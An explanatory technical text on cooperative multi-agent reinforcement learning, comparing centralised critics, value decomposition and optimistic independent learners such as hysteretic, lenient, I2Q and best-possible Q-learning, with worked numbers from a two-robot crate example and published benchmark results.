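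In networked learning, agents exchange messages with their neighbours. *Networked Agents In The Dark* presents one such method, DNA-MARL, in which agents compute their own updates and reach consensus through local messages. It is meant for settings where privacy matters and some messages are lost. Jiang and colleagues point out that networked agents communicate after training as well as during it, so the links must keep working after deployment.

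In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents may use one another's information while they train but act on their own observations afterwards. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls this the most common arrangement and the only one that requires a separate training phase. That phase usually takes place in a simulator, where one program already holds every agent's observations and actions, so they are easy to share. Without such a phase, the agents have to learn while carrying out their task.

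### Why knowing the joint action restores fixed dynamics

An independent learner's induced dynamics change because they average over actions it cannot see. A trainer that records those actions has no need to average. Once the state and all the actions are known, it makes no difference to the environment how the agents chose them. If a stands for the joint action and π for the policies of all the agents, then

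P(s′ | s, a, π) = P(s′ | s, a)

In the crate example, a trainer with access to both robots' actions can store one value for each joint action (0.3, −0.3 or 0), and these values stay the same when the partner's policy changes. Old transitions in a replay buffer remain valid for the same reason.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, an actor-critic method based on this identity. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates action values and is needed only in training. The actor μ_i receives only the agent's own observation o_i. The critic Q_i receives all agents' actions and some information x about the state, which in the simplest case consists of all their observations.

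The agents store their joint experience in a replay buffer. To update a critic, the trainer draws a stored transition and moves the critic's estimate towards the target

y = r_i + γ · Q′_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N), where a′_j = μ′_j(o′_j)

The primes on Q and μ mark slowly updated copies of the networks, and the primes on x, a and o mark values at the next step. To update an actor, the trainer replaces agent i's stored action with the one its actor would choose now, uses the critic to find which small change to that action would raise the value, and adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the agents keep their actors and discard the critics.

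The target requires every teammate's policy. Lowe and colleagues therefore offer a variant in which each agent learns to approximate each teammate's policy from the teammate's observations and the actions it took in response. The agents no longer have to share their policies, but they still have to share their observations and actions. Later methods try to infer the actions as well.

### What a central critic leaves unsolved

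Although the dynamics are now fixed, the values still change, because the critic's target depends on the actions that teammates will take at the next step, and so on their current policies. The crate task does not show this because it ends after one step. Suppose that, if the crate moves, the robots get a second round with the same rewards, in which one robot always pushes and its partner pushes with probability p. The second round is worth −0.18 if p is 0.2 and +0.18 if p is 0.8. If both robots push in the first round, the crate moves with probability 0.9. With no discounting (γ = 1), if p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of pushing together in the first round rises from 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.18) = 0.138 to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.462. The critic has to track this change even though it sees every action.

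A central critic also doesn't change the average direction in which an actor learns. Like Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, a robot must still average the joint values over what its partner might do, so it learns to wait if the partner rarely pushes. But it adapts faster when the partner changes, because the joint values are already right. MADDPG loses some of this speed because its actor update takes the teammates' actions from the replay buffer, which mixes old behaviour with new.

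Individual updates can become noisier, too. If the partner pushes half the time, the joint value of a push jumps between 0.3 and −0.3, while an accurate local critic would give its average, 0, every time. Lowe and colleagues show how fast noise can grow with team size when agents learn directly from the team's reward. Suppose each of N agents picks one of two actions at random, and the team earns 1 only if all of them pick the first. An update based on a single trial points in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is 25% for two agents and about 0.1% for ten. (Their proposition as printed rewards any unanimous choice, but the true gradient would then be zero at the starting point, so the argument needs the narrower reward.)

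COMA, a method from the same period, reduces this noise by comparing an agent's action with its alternatives while holding the teammates' actions fixed:

A_i = Q(h, a) − Σ_{a′_i} π_i(a′_i | h_i) · Q(h, a′_i, a_-i)

where h_i is agent i's history and h is the history of the whole team. If a robot pushes half the time, a push earns an advantage of +0.3 when its partner also pushes and −0.15 when its partner waits. The robot gets credit only for its own contribution. With the partner at p = 0.2, though, the average still favours waiting by 0.12.

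After training, the actor has no more information about its teammates than it would have had without a critic. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) notes that policies trained with MADDPG can be brittle when other agents change. Lowe and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed training several sub-policies per agent and picking one at random for each episode, so that each agent trains with varied partners. This prepares an agent for the average of the partners it has trained with, but it may still fail with a very different one.

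### Splitting a joint value into individual ones

Q-learning on joint actions avoids the moving target because it uses the value of the best next joint action instead of the one teammates would currently choose. In the two-round crate task, both pushing in the first round would be worth 0.3 plus a 0.9 chance of another 0.3, or 0.57, whatever the partner's current policy. But the agents must eventually act separately, so each needs a value function that depends only on its own history and action.

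Value decomposition methods learn such functions by combining them into a joint value and training the combination on the team's reward. For the agents to act well alone, the best individual actions must together form the best joint action:

argmax_a Q(h, a) = ( argmax_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax_{a_N} Q_N(h_N, a_N) )

The individual-global-max condition requires that the agents' individually highest-valued actions together form the highest-valued joint action. It concerns only which action ranks highest, so the individual values need not predict reward accurately. It also reduces the computation needed for training. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, but under this condition the trainer can find the best one by comparing two values per agent.

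Value decomposition networks (VDN) meet the condition by adding the individual values. QMIX combines them with a neural network that has non-negative weights, so raising an agent's value never lowers the joint value. This allows more complicated combinations than a sum, and the weights can depend on the state.

Neither can represent the action values in the crate example. In a sum, the values of "both push" and "both wait" must add up to the same total as the values of the two mismatched actions, but here the totals are 0.3 and −0.6. QMIX fails because a robot should prefer pushing if its partner pushes and waiting if its partner waits, but a monotonic combination allows only one preference for a given history. More generally, Amato says QMIX should fail when an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same moment.

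The failure can bring back the averaging that sharing was meant to remove. Suppose VDN fits the crate's values by least squares to data in which each robot pushes independently with probability p. Its value for pushing then exceeds its value for waiting by 0.9p − 0.3, which is the same formula as for an independent learner, with the same break-even point of p = 1/3. At p = 0.2, relative overgeneralisation again leads both robots to learn to wait, even though the training data included every joint action.

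These methods fail because of how they combine values, since individual values that rank pushing first would satisfy the condition. A later method, QPLEX, can represent any joint values that satisfy the condition, provided its weights depend on the agents' joint history. Common implementations supply only the state, so they lose some of this generality. Amato rated QPLEX among the best-performing centrally trained methods in late 2024.

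### The evidence from independent PPO

These limits raise the question of how much central training helps in practice. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave an early reason for doubt in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* They tested independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs PPO with its own local value function, on a set of combat scenarios where each agent controls one unit. IPPO matched or beat the leading joint-learning methods with little tuning. The researchers suggested that IPPO might be robust to some forms of non-stationarity, and later work examines whether PPO's limit on policy changes explains this.

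In 2022, Yu and colleagues introduced MAPPO, which keeps the PPO update but gives the agents a central value function. It became one of the most widely used centrally trained methods. The value function takes the state or all agents' histories as input, but not their actions. It therefore still averages over all agents' current policies, so the identity that justifies MADDPG does not apply. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO measures the benefit of pooling observations, but not of knowing the joint action.

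*Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods in a particle world and a simulated warehouse, with five training seeds per setting. In the main tasks, two agents first inspect eight candidate jobs with a sensor that is right 85% of the time. Two other agents later use this evidence to choose which jobs to carry out. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the three timetables in which the two groups' working periods could overlap.

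| Environment | IPPO | MAPPO | IPPO with extra supervision | MAPPO with extra supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world, basic | 67.4 | 70.2 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Particle world, advanced | 67.9 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Warehouse, basic | 78.7 | 71.4 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| Warehouse, advanced | 67.0 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

In the twelve comparisons behind the two plain columns, IPPO did better in six and MAPPO in six. The largest difference, about seven points in the basic warehouse, favoured IPPO. MAPPO's standard errors there reached 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence that its central critic did harm, but there is no sign that the critic helped overall.

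The extra supervision helped far more than a central critic did. It trained the early agents to make the most informative inspections and taught the later ones from the outcomes of jobs they had attempted. It relied on knowledge of the task, such as the sensor's accuracy and how often each job was worth doing. When agents had this supervision, the choice of critic made almost no difference. A central critic may have helped so little because the missing information in these tasks was more about the jobs than the teammates.

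These findings fit those of Atif and colleagues, who found no consistent advantage for centralised Q-learning in their small grid world. None of these experiments shows that sharing is useless when success depends on simultaneous actions, as it does at the crate.

### Using the central critic only where it helps

A central critic may reward an actor for behaviour that depends on information the actor will never have. To limit this, *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2026) evaluates one critic twice at each step. One evaluation uses the whole state, and the other hides everything the agent cannot currently observe. Both learn to predict the same return, and each yields an advantage, A_G for the global evaluation and A_L for the local one.

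When the two advantages have the same sign, the actor learns from A_L. When they disagree on whether the action was better than expected, a gate opens:

gate = tanh( max(0, −A_G · A_L) / M )

mixed advantage = gate · A_G + (1 − gate) · A_L

M measures how widely the products A_G · A_L vary within the batch. For example, if A_G is 0.5, A_L is −0.4 and M is 0.2, the gate is 0.76 and the mixed advantage is 0.29. The actor then makes the action more likely, although the local evaluation alone would have made it less likely.

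The researchers tested this in three domains. Agents searched for targets with short-range sensors, collected samples with noisy observations, or fought fires while teammates left and returned. Each domain had two settings with an information gap and a control without one. TANDEM had the highest mean return of seven methods in eight of the nine settings. The table compares TANDEM with MAPPO and with two altered versions of TANDEM, one whose actor used only the local advantage and one whose actor used only the global advantage.

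| Setting | MAPPO | TANDEM | Local advantage only | Global advantage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, small | 2.63 | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.12 |
| Search, larger | 5.48 | 6.91 | 7.14 | 9.10 |
| Search, control | 5.99 | 6.29 | 6.72 | 6.67 |
| Sampling, low noise | 37.42 | 38.87 | 40.32 | 40.21 |
| Sampling, high noise | 31.68 | 37.79 | 36.71 | 36.92 |
| Sampling, control | 39.19 | 41.16 | 41.16 | 41.16 |
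| Fires, slower spread | 251.5 | 290.1 | 272.6 | 288.0 |
| Fires, faster spread | 315.3 | 306.6 | 309.8 | 298.0 |
| Fires, control | 42.40 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

The gate accounts for little of TANDEM's lead. Using only the local advantage significantly lowered the return in one setting, the fires with slower spread. Using only the global advantage significantly raised it in the larger search, where the full method was supposed to benefit from withholding the global view. In the sampling and fire controls, both evaluations receive the same information and the gate never opens, yet TANDEM still beat MAPPO. Its different critic architecture probably accounts for part of the lead. Saleh Abadi and colleagues list a comparison with matched architectures as future work.

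All the results come from one training seed per method. The significance tests cover variation between 100 evaluation episodes, but another training run might rank the methods differently. The local-only version isn't an independent learner, because its critic still learned from a return computed with the global state. The researchers tested three learners without centralised training but left them out of the table of TANDEM's variants.

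### Collaborators that an agent can never observe

Physical constraints prevent some agents from coordinating directly with others they depend on. In *Multi-Agent RL with Invisible Collaborators*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) study how to assign credit to each agent in such a team. Their method, marginal advantage estimation, estimates each agent's contribution by masking features in the learned representation, whereas COMA estimates how the value would change if an agent took a different action. They argue that their method reduces the variance of the learning signal, and report consistent improvements over strong baselines across 18 tasks in a partitioned particle world and Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator.

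The advantage did not carry over to the inspection tasks described above. MAPPO with marginal advantage estimation completed 69.2% of these tasks on average over the same twelve settings, compared with 69.0% for plain MAPPO and 70.2% for IPPO. In these tasks, the agents act at different times and the later ones have access to the earlier ones' evidence, so the tasks may not need the kind of credit assignment that the method improves. Several researchers worked on both studies, so a poor implementation of the method is less likely to explain the result.

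### When sharing is impossible or not worth its cost

Sharing is often a matter of degree, and a setting that rules out one method may allow another.

| Method | What training requires from the agents |
|---|---|
| IPPO | Nothing beyond the shared reward |
| Networked learning | Messages between neighbours, also after training |
| MAPPO | All agents' observation histories, or the state |
| VDN | All agents' actions and individual values |
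| QMIX | The same, and usually the state |
| MADDPG with estimated policies | All agents' observations and actions |
| MADDPG | All agents' observations, actions and policies |

The trainer can receive the records after the agents have acted. If two warehouse robots have no radio link but return to the same charging station each night, a trainer could merge their logs there. In the crate example, each robot would need to share one bit per trial, as long as the robots number their trials the same way.

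Sharing is impossible if the agents' owners refuse to reveal even this much, or if nobody can combine the records before the next update. Changes in team membership rule out only some designs; TANDEM's critic, for example, accepts any number of agents. *ADAPT* also raises concerns about privacy and about how well centralised training scales to larger teams.

Sharing information during training may not be worthwhile even when it is possible. A developer with a simulator can train IPPO and a centrally trained method on the same budget and compare them over several training seeds. If the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, IPPO is the better choice because it is simpler. The comparison should include a method whose critic sees the joint action, since that is the benefit that matters most in the crate example and MAPPO's critic lacks it.

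Sharing is also not worth the effort if the trained agents will have to adapt to teammates that keep learning after deployment. Each agent is then an independent learner without the central critic, and the values the critic learned reflect policies that the teammates are abandoning.

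## Keeping independent learners and correcting how they use experience

Agents that cannot share information can still change how they learn from their own records of states, actions and rewards. Ordinary Q-learning with a replay buffer gives every stored transition the same weight and averages the results. When teammates are also learning, old transitions count as much as recent ones even though they reflect policies the teammates have since abandoned, and averaging lowers an action's estimated value whenever a teammate responds badly to it.

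### Old transitions in the replay buffer

Suppose a robot at the crate has a full replay buffer. It collected half the transitions while its partner pushed with probability 0.2, and the other half after the partner switched to 0.8. The partner therefore pushed in half of the stored trials, and the estimated advantage of pushing over waiting from the buffer is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15. With the current partner, the true advantage is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.42.

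Just after the switch, the buffer still favours waiting, for the same reason that a plain average of all past results does.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to keep the old data. Earlier researchers had used short buffers or none, which wastes experience and can make the training of a neural network less stable. One of their two methods is importance weighting, which multiplies the squared error on each stored transition by

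w = π_-i,now(a_-i | s) / π_-i,then(a_-i | s)

The numerator is the probability that the teammates would choose the same actions today, and the denominator is the probability that they would choose them at the time. At the crate, an old trial in which the partner pushed gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one in which it waited gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. In 100 old trials, the partner pushed about 20 times and waited about 80 times. After weighting, these count as 80 pushes and 20 waits, which matches how the partner behaves now. New trials have a weight of 1, so the whole buffer gives the correct gain of 0.42.

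The correction makes estimates noisier because a few transitions carry most of the weight. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the crate, 1,000 old trials are equivalent to about 308 fresh ones. If there were four partners and all had changed in the same way, their weights would multiply, and 1,000 old trials would be equivalent to about nine fresh ones.

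Importance weighting also needs information that an independent learner lacks. The robot could infer from the reward whether its partner pushed, but it would still need to know how likely a push was when the experience was recorded and how likely it is now. Foerster and colleagues could supply these probabilities because they trained all the agents together and knew every policy. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) accordingly describes this work as a remedy for centralised learning. Giving recent transitions more weight is a cruder correction that needs no probabilities, and some methods for inferring teammates' actions use it.

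### Dating experience with a fingerprint

The second method of Foerster and colleagues leaves the old transitions unchanged but tells the agent how old they are. In principle, an agent's values would stop drifting if they took the teammates' policies as an input. Those policies may be neural networks with very many parameters, but the buffer contains only transitions from policies the teammates actually had during training, so a marker of when each transition was collected is enough.

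Foerster and colleagues call such a marker a fingerprint. They add the training iteration number e and the exploration rate ε to the agent's observation, so the value function becomes Q(o, ε, e, a). A robot at the crate could then learn that early in training pushing was worth 0.12 less than waiting, and that it is now worth 0.42 more, without mixing the two periods. When the robot acts, it enters the current e and ε.

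The fingerprint needs no messages between agents, but it works only if the agent's own iteration number is informative about its teammates' policies. If a partner joins late or restarts its training, the same iteration number can correspond to two different policies. The current iteration is also always slightly later than any in the buffer, so the network has to extrapolate. Once the teammates have settled, the network must learn that many different fingerprints have the same value, which Foerster and colleagues acknowledge makes the function harder to fit.

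They tested both methods in StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine, saw only the area around it, and shared a reward for damage to the enemy and for the team's remaining health. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The researchers limited the importance weights to between 0.01 and 2 to reduce the noise, but this limit can also distort the estimate. In the crate example, it would cut the weight of 4 to 2 and lower the estimated gain from 0.42 to 0.375.

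Agents without a replay buffer did worst in every case, so even uncorrected old data was better than none. Among agents whose networks had no memory, importance weighting improved results slightly and fingerprints improved them greatly. Combining the two gave no further improvement. As exploration decreased, most importance weights fell to about the exploration rate or below, so few stored transitions still had much influence.

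For networks with memory, neither method helped in the three-marine battle, though fingerprints still helped in the five-marine one. These networks could partly infer an episode's age from what happened in it, since random-looking moves by allies are a sign of early training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by using a simple linear model to predict the exploration rate from the network's internal state. Fingerprints will therefore probably help less when agents already have memory.

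### How averages hide the best joint action

Even with perfectly up-to-date data, an agent learns only how well its actions work with its current teammates, so two robots that rarely push will still learn to wait.

Jiang and Lu's *I2Q* tests independent learners on a harder case, a one-step game with three actions. The middle columns of the table give the team's reward.

| Agent's action | Partner plays first | Partner plays second | Partner plays third | Average with a random partner | Best result |
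|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.33 | 8 |
| Second | −12 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Third | −12 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 6 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose the first action. But that action has the lowest average reward when the partner acts randomly, so relative overgeneralisation leads both agents away from it.

If the partner plays the first action with probability q and divides the rest evenly between the other two, the first action is worth 8q − 12(1 − q) = 20q − 12 on average, and each of the others is worth −12q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 15q. The first action is best only when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If the partner divides the rest unevenly, the threshold is higher, up to 9/19 or about 47%.

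More exploration does not help, because even a partner that always explores plays the first action only a third of the time. Once both agents start to avoid the first action, q falls further and the average gets worse. Fresh data, importance weights and fingerprints do not fix this problem, because they only make the average more accurate.

Wei and Luke distinguish learners that judge an action by its average result from those that judge it by its maximum. The first action has a maximum of 8 and the others have 6, so agents that judge by the maximum find the best joint action.

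### Full optimism and random outcomes

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, judges actions by their maximum. It raises an estimate when a better result arrives and ignores every worse one:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) )

This update is optimistic because it assumes that a bad outcome was a teammate's fault and that the teammate will do better in future. Estimates have to start low, or no result would replace them. If both agents in the three-action game explore at random, they both choose the first action in about one trial in nine. Once this has happened, each agent values that action at 8, and later mismatches cannot lower the value.

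The update also removes the non-stationarity, because the value an agent ends up with depends on whether its teammates ever tried a combination, not how often. Their learning and exploration can therefore delay the agent in learning a good value, but never lower it once it is learned.

Maxima alone do not coordinate agents when two joint actions are equally good. If two robots get the same reward for both going left as for both going right, one may go left and the other right. Distributed Q-learning handles this by having each agent keep its current action until that action's value is no longer the highest, so the agents tend to stay with the first good combination they find. Matignon and colleagues report that, with this addition, the method provably finds an optimal joint policy in deterministic cooperative games.

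In a random environment, the maximum can also come from good luck. Suppose the crate is heavier and moves only half the time when both robots push. Pushing together then gives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so both robots should wait, which gives 0. But the first time the crate moves, each robot records a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for pushing. Neither robot ever lowers that value, so both keep pushing even though their average reward is negative.

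### Partial optimism

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, accepts bad outcomes but learns from them more slowly. It computes the same target, r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′), and uses two learning rates, with α larger than β:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (target − Q(s, a)) if the target is at least Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · (target − Q(s, a)) otherwise

If β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning. If β is zero, bad outcomes have no effect, as in distributed Q-learning.

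In between, an estimate settles roughly where the upward and downward adjustments balance. With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a partner that chooses at random, the first action in the three-action game settles at 4.67 and the others at 4. The agent finds the right action, as it would for any β below one sixth of α. With the heavy crate and the same learning rates, pushing settles at 0.22 and waiting at −0.03, so the robot wrongly pushes. It would wait only if β were more than about 0.59 times α. No single ratio of the two rates works in both tasks, and an independent learner does not know in advance which kind of task it faces.

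Omidshafiei and colleagues combined the hysteretic update with recurrent neural networks for partially observable tasks. They chose this update over distributed Q-learning because it lets an inflated value eventually fall.

Lenient learning changes the degree of optimism over time. Early in training, teammates explore a lot and most bad outcomes are their doing. Later, a bad outcome is better evidence about the action itself. In the version of Wei and Luke, each state–action pair has a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent uses it. The agent always learns from results that are at least as good as its estimate. It learns from a worse result with probability

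1 − exp( −1 / (θ · T(s, a)) )

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, an agent accepts about 2% of bad results at the start and 63% after some 780 uses, when T has fallen to 1. In tasks with several steps, the agent also mixes in some of the next state's temperature. This keeps it lenient in early states until it has learned what the later ones are worth.

The three-action game shows why the switch to averages can succeed. Once optimism has led both agents to the first action, each plays it far more often than 3/7 of the time, so the average also favours it.

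At the heavy crate, the same mechanism works against the team. If early luck has led both robots to push, a robot that starts averaging will learn that pushing loses 0.1 per trial. But waiting while the partner pushes loses 0.3, so pushing still looks better as long as the partner pushes more than 60% of the time. The robots therefore stay with the wrong joint action even though their values are accurate.

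Researchers have applied the same schedule in other forms. In *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, agents switch to learning from averages after a fixed period. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends leniency to neural networks with a replay buffer. The agent stores its current leniency with each transition and uses that value whenever it replays the transition, so a bad result from early training still counts for little.

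### How the optimistic methods compare

Wei and Luke compared seven independent learners and tuned each one separately for every game. Several of their games were versions of the climbing game, in which the best joint action gives a reward of 11 and some mismatches give −30. The table shows each method's place in their ranking by the number of runs that found the best joint action. Methods in neighbouring places do not always differ significantly.

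| Method | Fixed rewards | One reward random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 1st | 5th | 4th |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 2nd | 4th | 5th |
| Lenient learning | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 6th | 6th | 6th |

The pattern fits the argument about luck. Every optimistic method ranked above ordinary Q-learning, but no method completely solved the version in which all rewards were random. The best setting of θ fell as more rewards became random, from 10 million with fixed rewards to 1,000 with one random reward and 10 with all rewards random. Under the formula, these settings keep agents lenient for about 4,000, 2,160 and 1,240 uses of an action, respectively.

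Wei and Luke could tune θ because they knew the right answer to each game. A developer with a new task can only compare the returns of the trained teams, and this comparison does not reveal a better joint action that no team has found.

The evidence also favours leniency under random rewards when agents use neural networks. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the optimal policy in a task where agents carry an object together.

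### Learning from ideal transitions

I2Q takes the optimistic assumption further and has each agent learn as if its teammates already responded perfectly. For each of its own actions, agent i considers the teammates' best reply, which is the combination that maximises the optimal joint value Q(s, a_i, a_-i). The transition probabilities under that reply are the ideal transition probabilities:

P_ideal(s′ | s, a_i) = P(s′ | s, a_i, best reply to a_i in s)

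Ideal transition probabilities depend only on the game, so they stay fixed however the teammates learn. Q-learning with these probabilities converges to the highest value each action can have across the teammates' possible actions, max_{a_-i} Q(s, a_i, a_-i). In the three-action game, those values are 8, 6 and 6. If there is only one optimal joint policy, agents that each choose their highest-valued action will together follow it.

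The agent does not know the best reply, but in a deterministic environment it can find out where that reply leads. Jiang and Lu have it learn the value of moving from one state to the next, whoever caused the move:

Q_ss(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ · max_s″ Q_ss(s′, s″)

The maximum covers all states that can follow s′. No actions appear in this equation, so a change in the teammates' policies cannot make it wrong. The agents also see the same states, so they all arrive at the same values without communicating. For each of its actions, an agent then finds the most valuable state that has ever followed that action, and gives the action the value of moving to that state.

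With neural networks, the agent cannot search through all past next states. It trains a model f(s, a_i) to predict the ideal one by maximising

λ · Q_ss(s, f(s, a_i)) − ( f(s, a_i) − s′ )²

The first term favours valuable states, and the second keeps the prediction close to next states that have occurred. If λ is too small, the model predicts an ordinary next state and the optimism disappears. If λ is too large, the model predicts states the agents cannot reach.

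Tabular distributed Q-learning reaches the same values as I2Q in a deterministic environment. One likely advantage of I2Q is that its estimates can fall as well as rise, so a network's random errors don't accumulate in one direction.

The proof requires a deterministic environment, a single optimal joint policy, agents that observe the whole state, and a reward that depends only on the state and the next state. Where there are several optimal joint policies, Jiang and Lu break the tie by adding a small random bonus to each transition, which keeps the loss in performance within a chosen tolerance. All agents must use the same bonuses, so they need to agree on a random seed beforehand.

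The first condition matters more. If P* is the probability that the predicted next state really follows the best reply, Jiang and Lu show that the error in an action's value is at most

( (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) ) · (1 − P*) / (1 − γ · P*)

taking the worst case over states and actions. The first factor is the whole range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99, the second factor is 0.92 when P* is 0.9, and still 0.50 when P* is 0.99. The bound therefore says almost nothing unless the environment is very nearly deterministic. At the heavy crate, an I2Q agent with a table would make the same mistake as a distributed Q-learner, because the best state that ever followed a push is one in which the crate moved.

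I2Q performed better in experiments than the bound suggests. In the three-action game, it found the best joint action, while ordinary independent Q-learning did not converge. I2Q also reached the optimum in randomly generated games of three to six steps, with 100 tested at each length. More exploration made I2Q learn faster but made ordinary Q-learning worse. This follows from the theory, since a teammate's random action adds useful information to Q_ss but distorts the average that ordinary Q-learning estimates.

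A harder test had two to five agents, each moving along its own line. They received a reward of up to 1 per step when all were near the centre, 0.3 when they were at a certain distance from it, and nothing in between. Over 100 steps, the best policy earns about 100, and the easier policy of staying at that distance earns about 30. Ordinary and hysteretic independent learners always settled on the easier policy, while I2Q could escape it.

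When Jiang and Lu added random noise to the movements of three agents, I2Q always escaped as long as the noise was at most 30% of the largest step an agent could take. At 40% and 50% it sometimes failed but still did significantly better than the ordinary learner.

### Averaging over chance but not over teammates

Distributed Q-learning fails at the heavy crate because it takes the maximum over individual results, which mix the partner's choice with the crate's luck. Best possible Q-learning (BQL), which Jiang and Lu (2023) introduced in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, separates the two. For each way the teammates might act, it first averages over the environment's randomness, and then takes the maximum over those averages:

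Q_i(s, a_i) ← max_{P_i} E_{s′ ~ P_i(· | s, a_i)} [ r + γ · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) ]

Here P_i ranges over the transition probabilities that agent i would face under each deterministic joint policy of its teammates. At the heavy crate, pushing is worth −0.1 if the partner pushes and −0.3 if the partner waits, so the best possible value of pushing is −0.1. The best possible value of waiting is 0, so both robots correctly wait.

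The next table compares the rules on both tasks. The averages and the hysteretic values assume a partner that chooses at random, and the hysteretic values also assume β = 0.1α.

| Rule | Three-action game: first action / others | Heavy crate: push / wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −5.33 / −2 (wrong) | −0.20 / −0.15 (right) |
| Distributed | 8 / 6 (right) | 0.4 / 0 (wrong) |
| Hysteretic | 4.67 / 4 (right) | 0.22 / −0.03 (wrong) |
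| Best possible | 8 / 6 (right) | −0.1 / 0 (right) |

Computing every possible average at each update would be too expensive. Jiang and Lu therefore use a simplified version, which picks one possible P_i at random, computes its average, and keeps the result only if it is higher than the current value:

Q_e(s, a_i) = E_{s′ ~ P_i(· | s, a_i)} [ r + γ · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) ]

Q_i(s, a_i) ← max( Q_i(s, a_i), Q_e(s, a_i) )

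They prove that this converges to the same ideal values as I2Q's, and in random environments too. If all values start at the lowest possible return, no update can push one above its ideal value, because every average comes from something the teammates could do. Since the values also never fall, they must converge. They cannot stop short of the ideal values, because the agent will eventually draw the best P_i again, and that update would raise them.

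The proof requires that every possible P_i keeps occurring, each average is exact, all agents see the state, and only one joint policy is optimal. If several are optimal, I2Q's random bonuses can again break ties.

Jiang and Lu meet the first of these conditions in the tabular case by dividing training into epochs. At the start of each epoch, every agent picks random actions for some states and its current best actions for the rest, and keeps these choices until the epoch ends. It stores the epoch's transitions in a separate buffer. Since no agent changes its policy during an epoch, each buffer reflects a single deterministic policy of the teammates, and the agent can safely average over the transitions in it. The agents exchange no data, but their epochs have to coincide, so they need a common clock or an agreed schedule.

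The method avoids non-stationarity, but it still has to explore joint actions. In the ideal case, it needs as many buffers as there are joint actions. The crate example needs four, four agents with four actions each need 256, and seventeen agents with two actions each would need 131,072. Jiang and Lu estimate that the method requires about as much experience as Q-learning on joint actions.

The averages also have to be accurate, because the maximum keeps any overestimate from a lucky buffer. At the heavy crate, a buffer with ten joint pushes has a 17% chance of making pushing look better than waiting. After ten such buffers, the chance that at least one has made pushing look better is 85%. With 100 joint pushes per buffer, the chance after ten buffers is 16%. But larger buffers leave time for fewer of them, and Jiang and Lu found that performance suffered when buffers were too small or too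 large.

The tabular method came very close to the optimal return in tests on 20 random games with four agents, 30 states and random transitions. Ordinary and hysteretic Q-learning did about equally badly, and I2Q and a method in which agents take turns to learn also fell short.

### From the proof to the neural network

For larger tasks, Jiang and Lu drop the separate buffers. Each agent explores as usual and stores all its experience in one replay buffer. One network learns Q_e from that buffer, as an ordinary independent learner would. A second network learns Q_i by moving it towards Q_e, with weight 1 when Q_e is higher than Q_i and a smaller weight λ when it is lower.

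Jiang and Lu argue that non-stationarity becomes useful here, because the teammates' changes give the buffer data from different transition probabilities. This holds only if the changes are large enough. A single buffer mixes the teammates' past policies, so Q_e averages over them rather than giving the value under any one deterministic policy. For the crate buffer with half its data from p = 0.2 and half from p = 0.8, Q_e for pushing is 0, while the ideal value is 0.3.

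This gap can decide the outcome in the three-action game. Suppose the agents have coordinated on the second action for long enough to give it a value of 6. The first action overtakes it only if 20q − 12 exceeds 6, so the partner must have played the first action in more than 90% of the relevant transitions. Agents that have settled on the second action will never produce such a buffer. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that, with one buffer, the guarantee would require the teammates to pass through almost the whole space of policies.

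In their random games, the single-buffer version beat ordinary Q-learning but did worse than the version with separate buffers. With neural networks, the single-buffer version did better than the one with separate buffers, because filling many buffers took too much experience.

The weight λ also departs from the proof, which corresponds to λ = 0. With a network, that setting lets random errors accumulate upwards and ruin the estimates. At λ = 1, the method becomes ordinary independent Q-learning. Jiang and Lu used 0.01 in the task with agents on a line, 0.1 and 0.4 in two football tasks, and 0.5 for simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. They used 0.8 or 0.85 in StarCraft, which made the method much closer to ordinary independent Q-learning than to the version in the proof.

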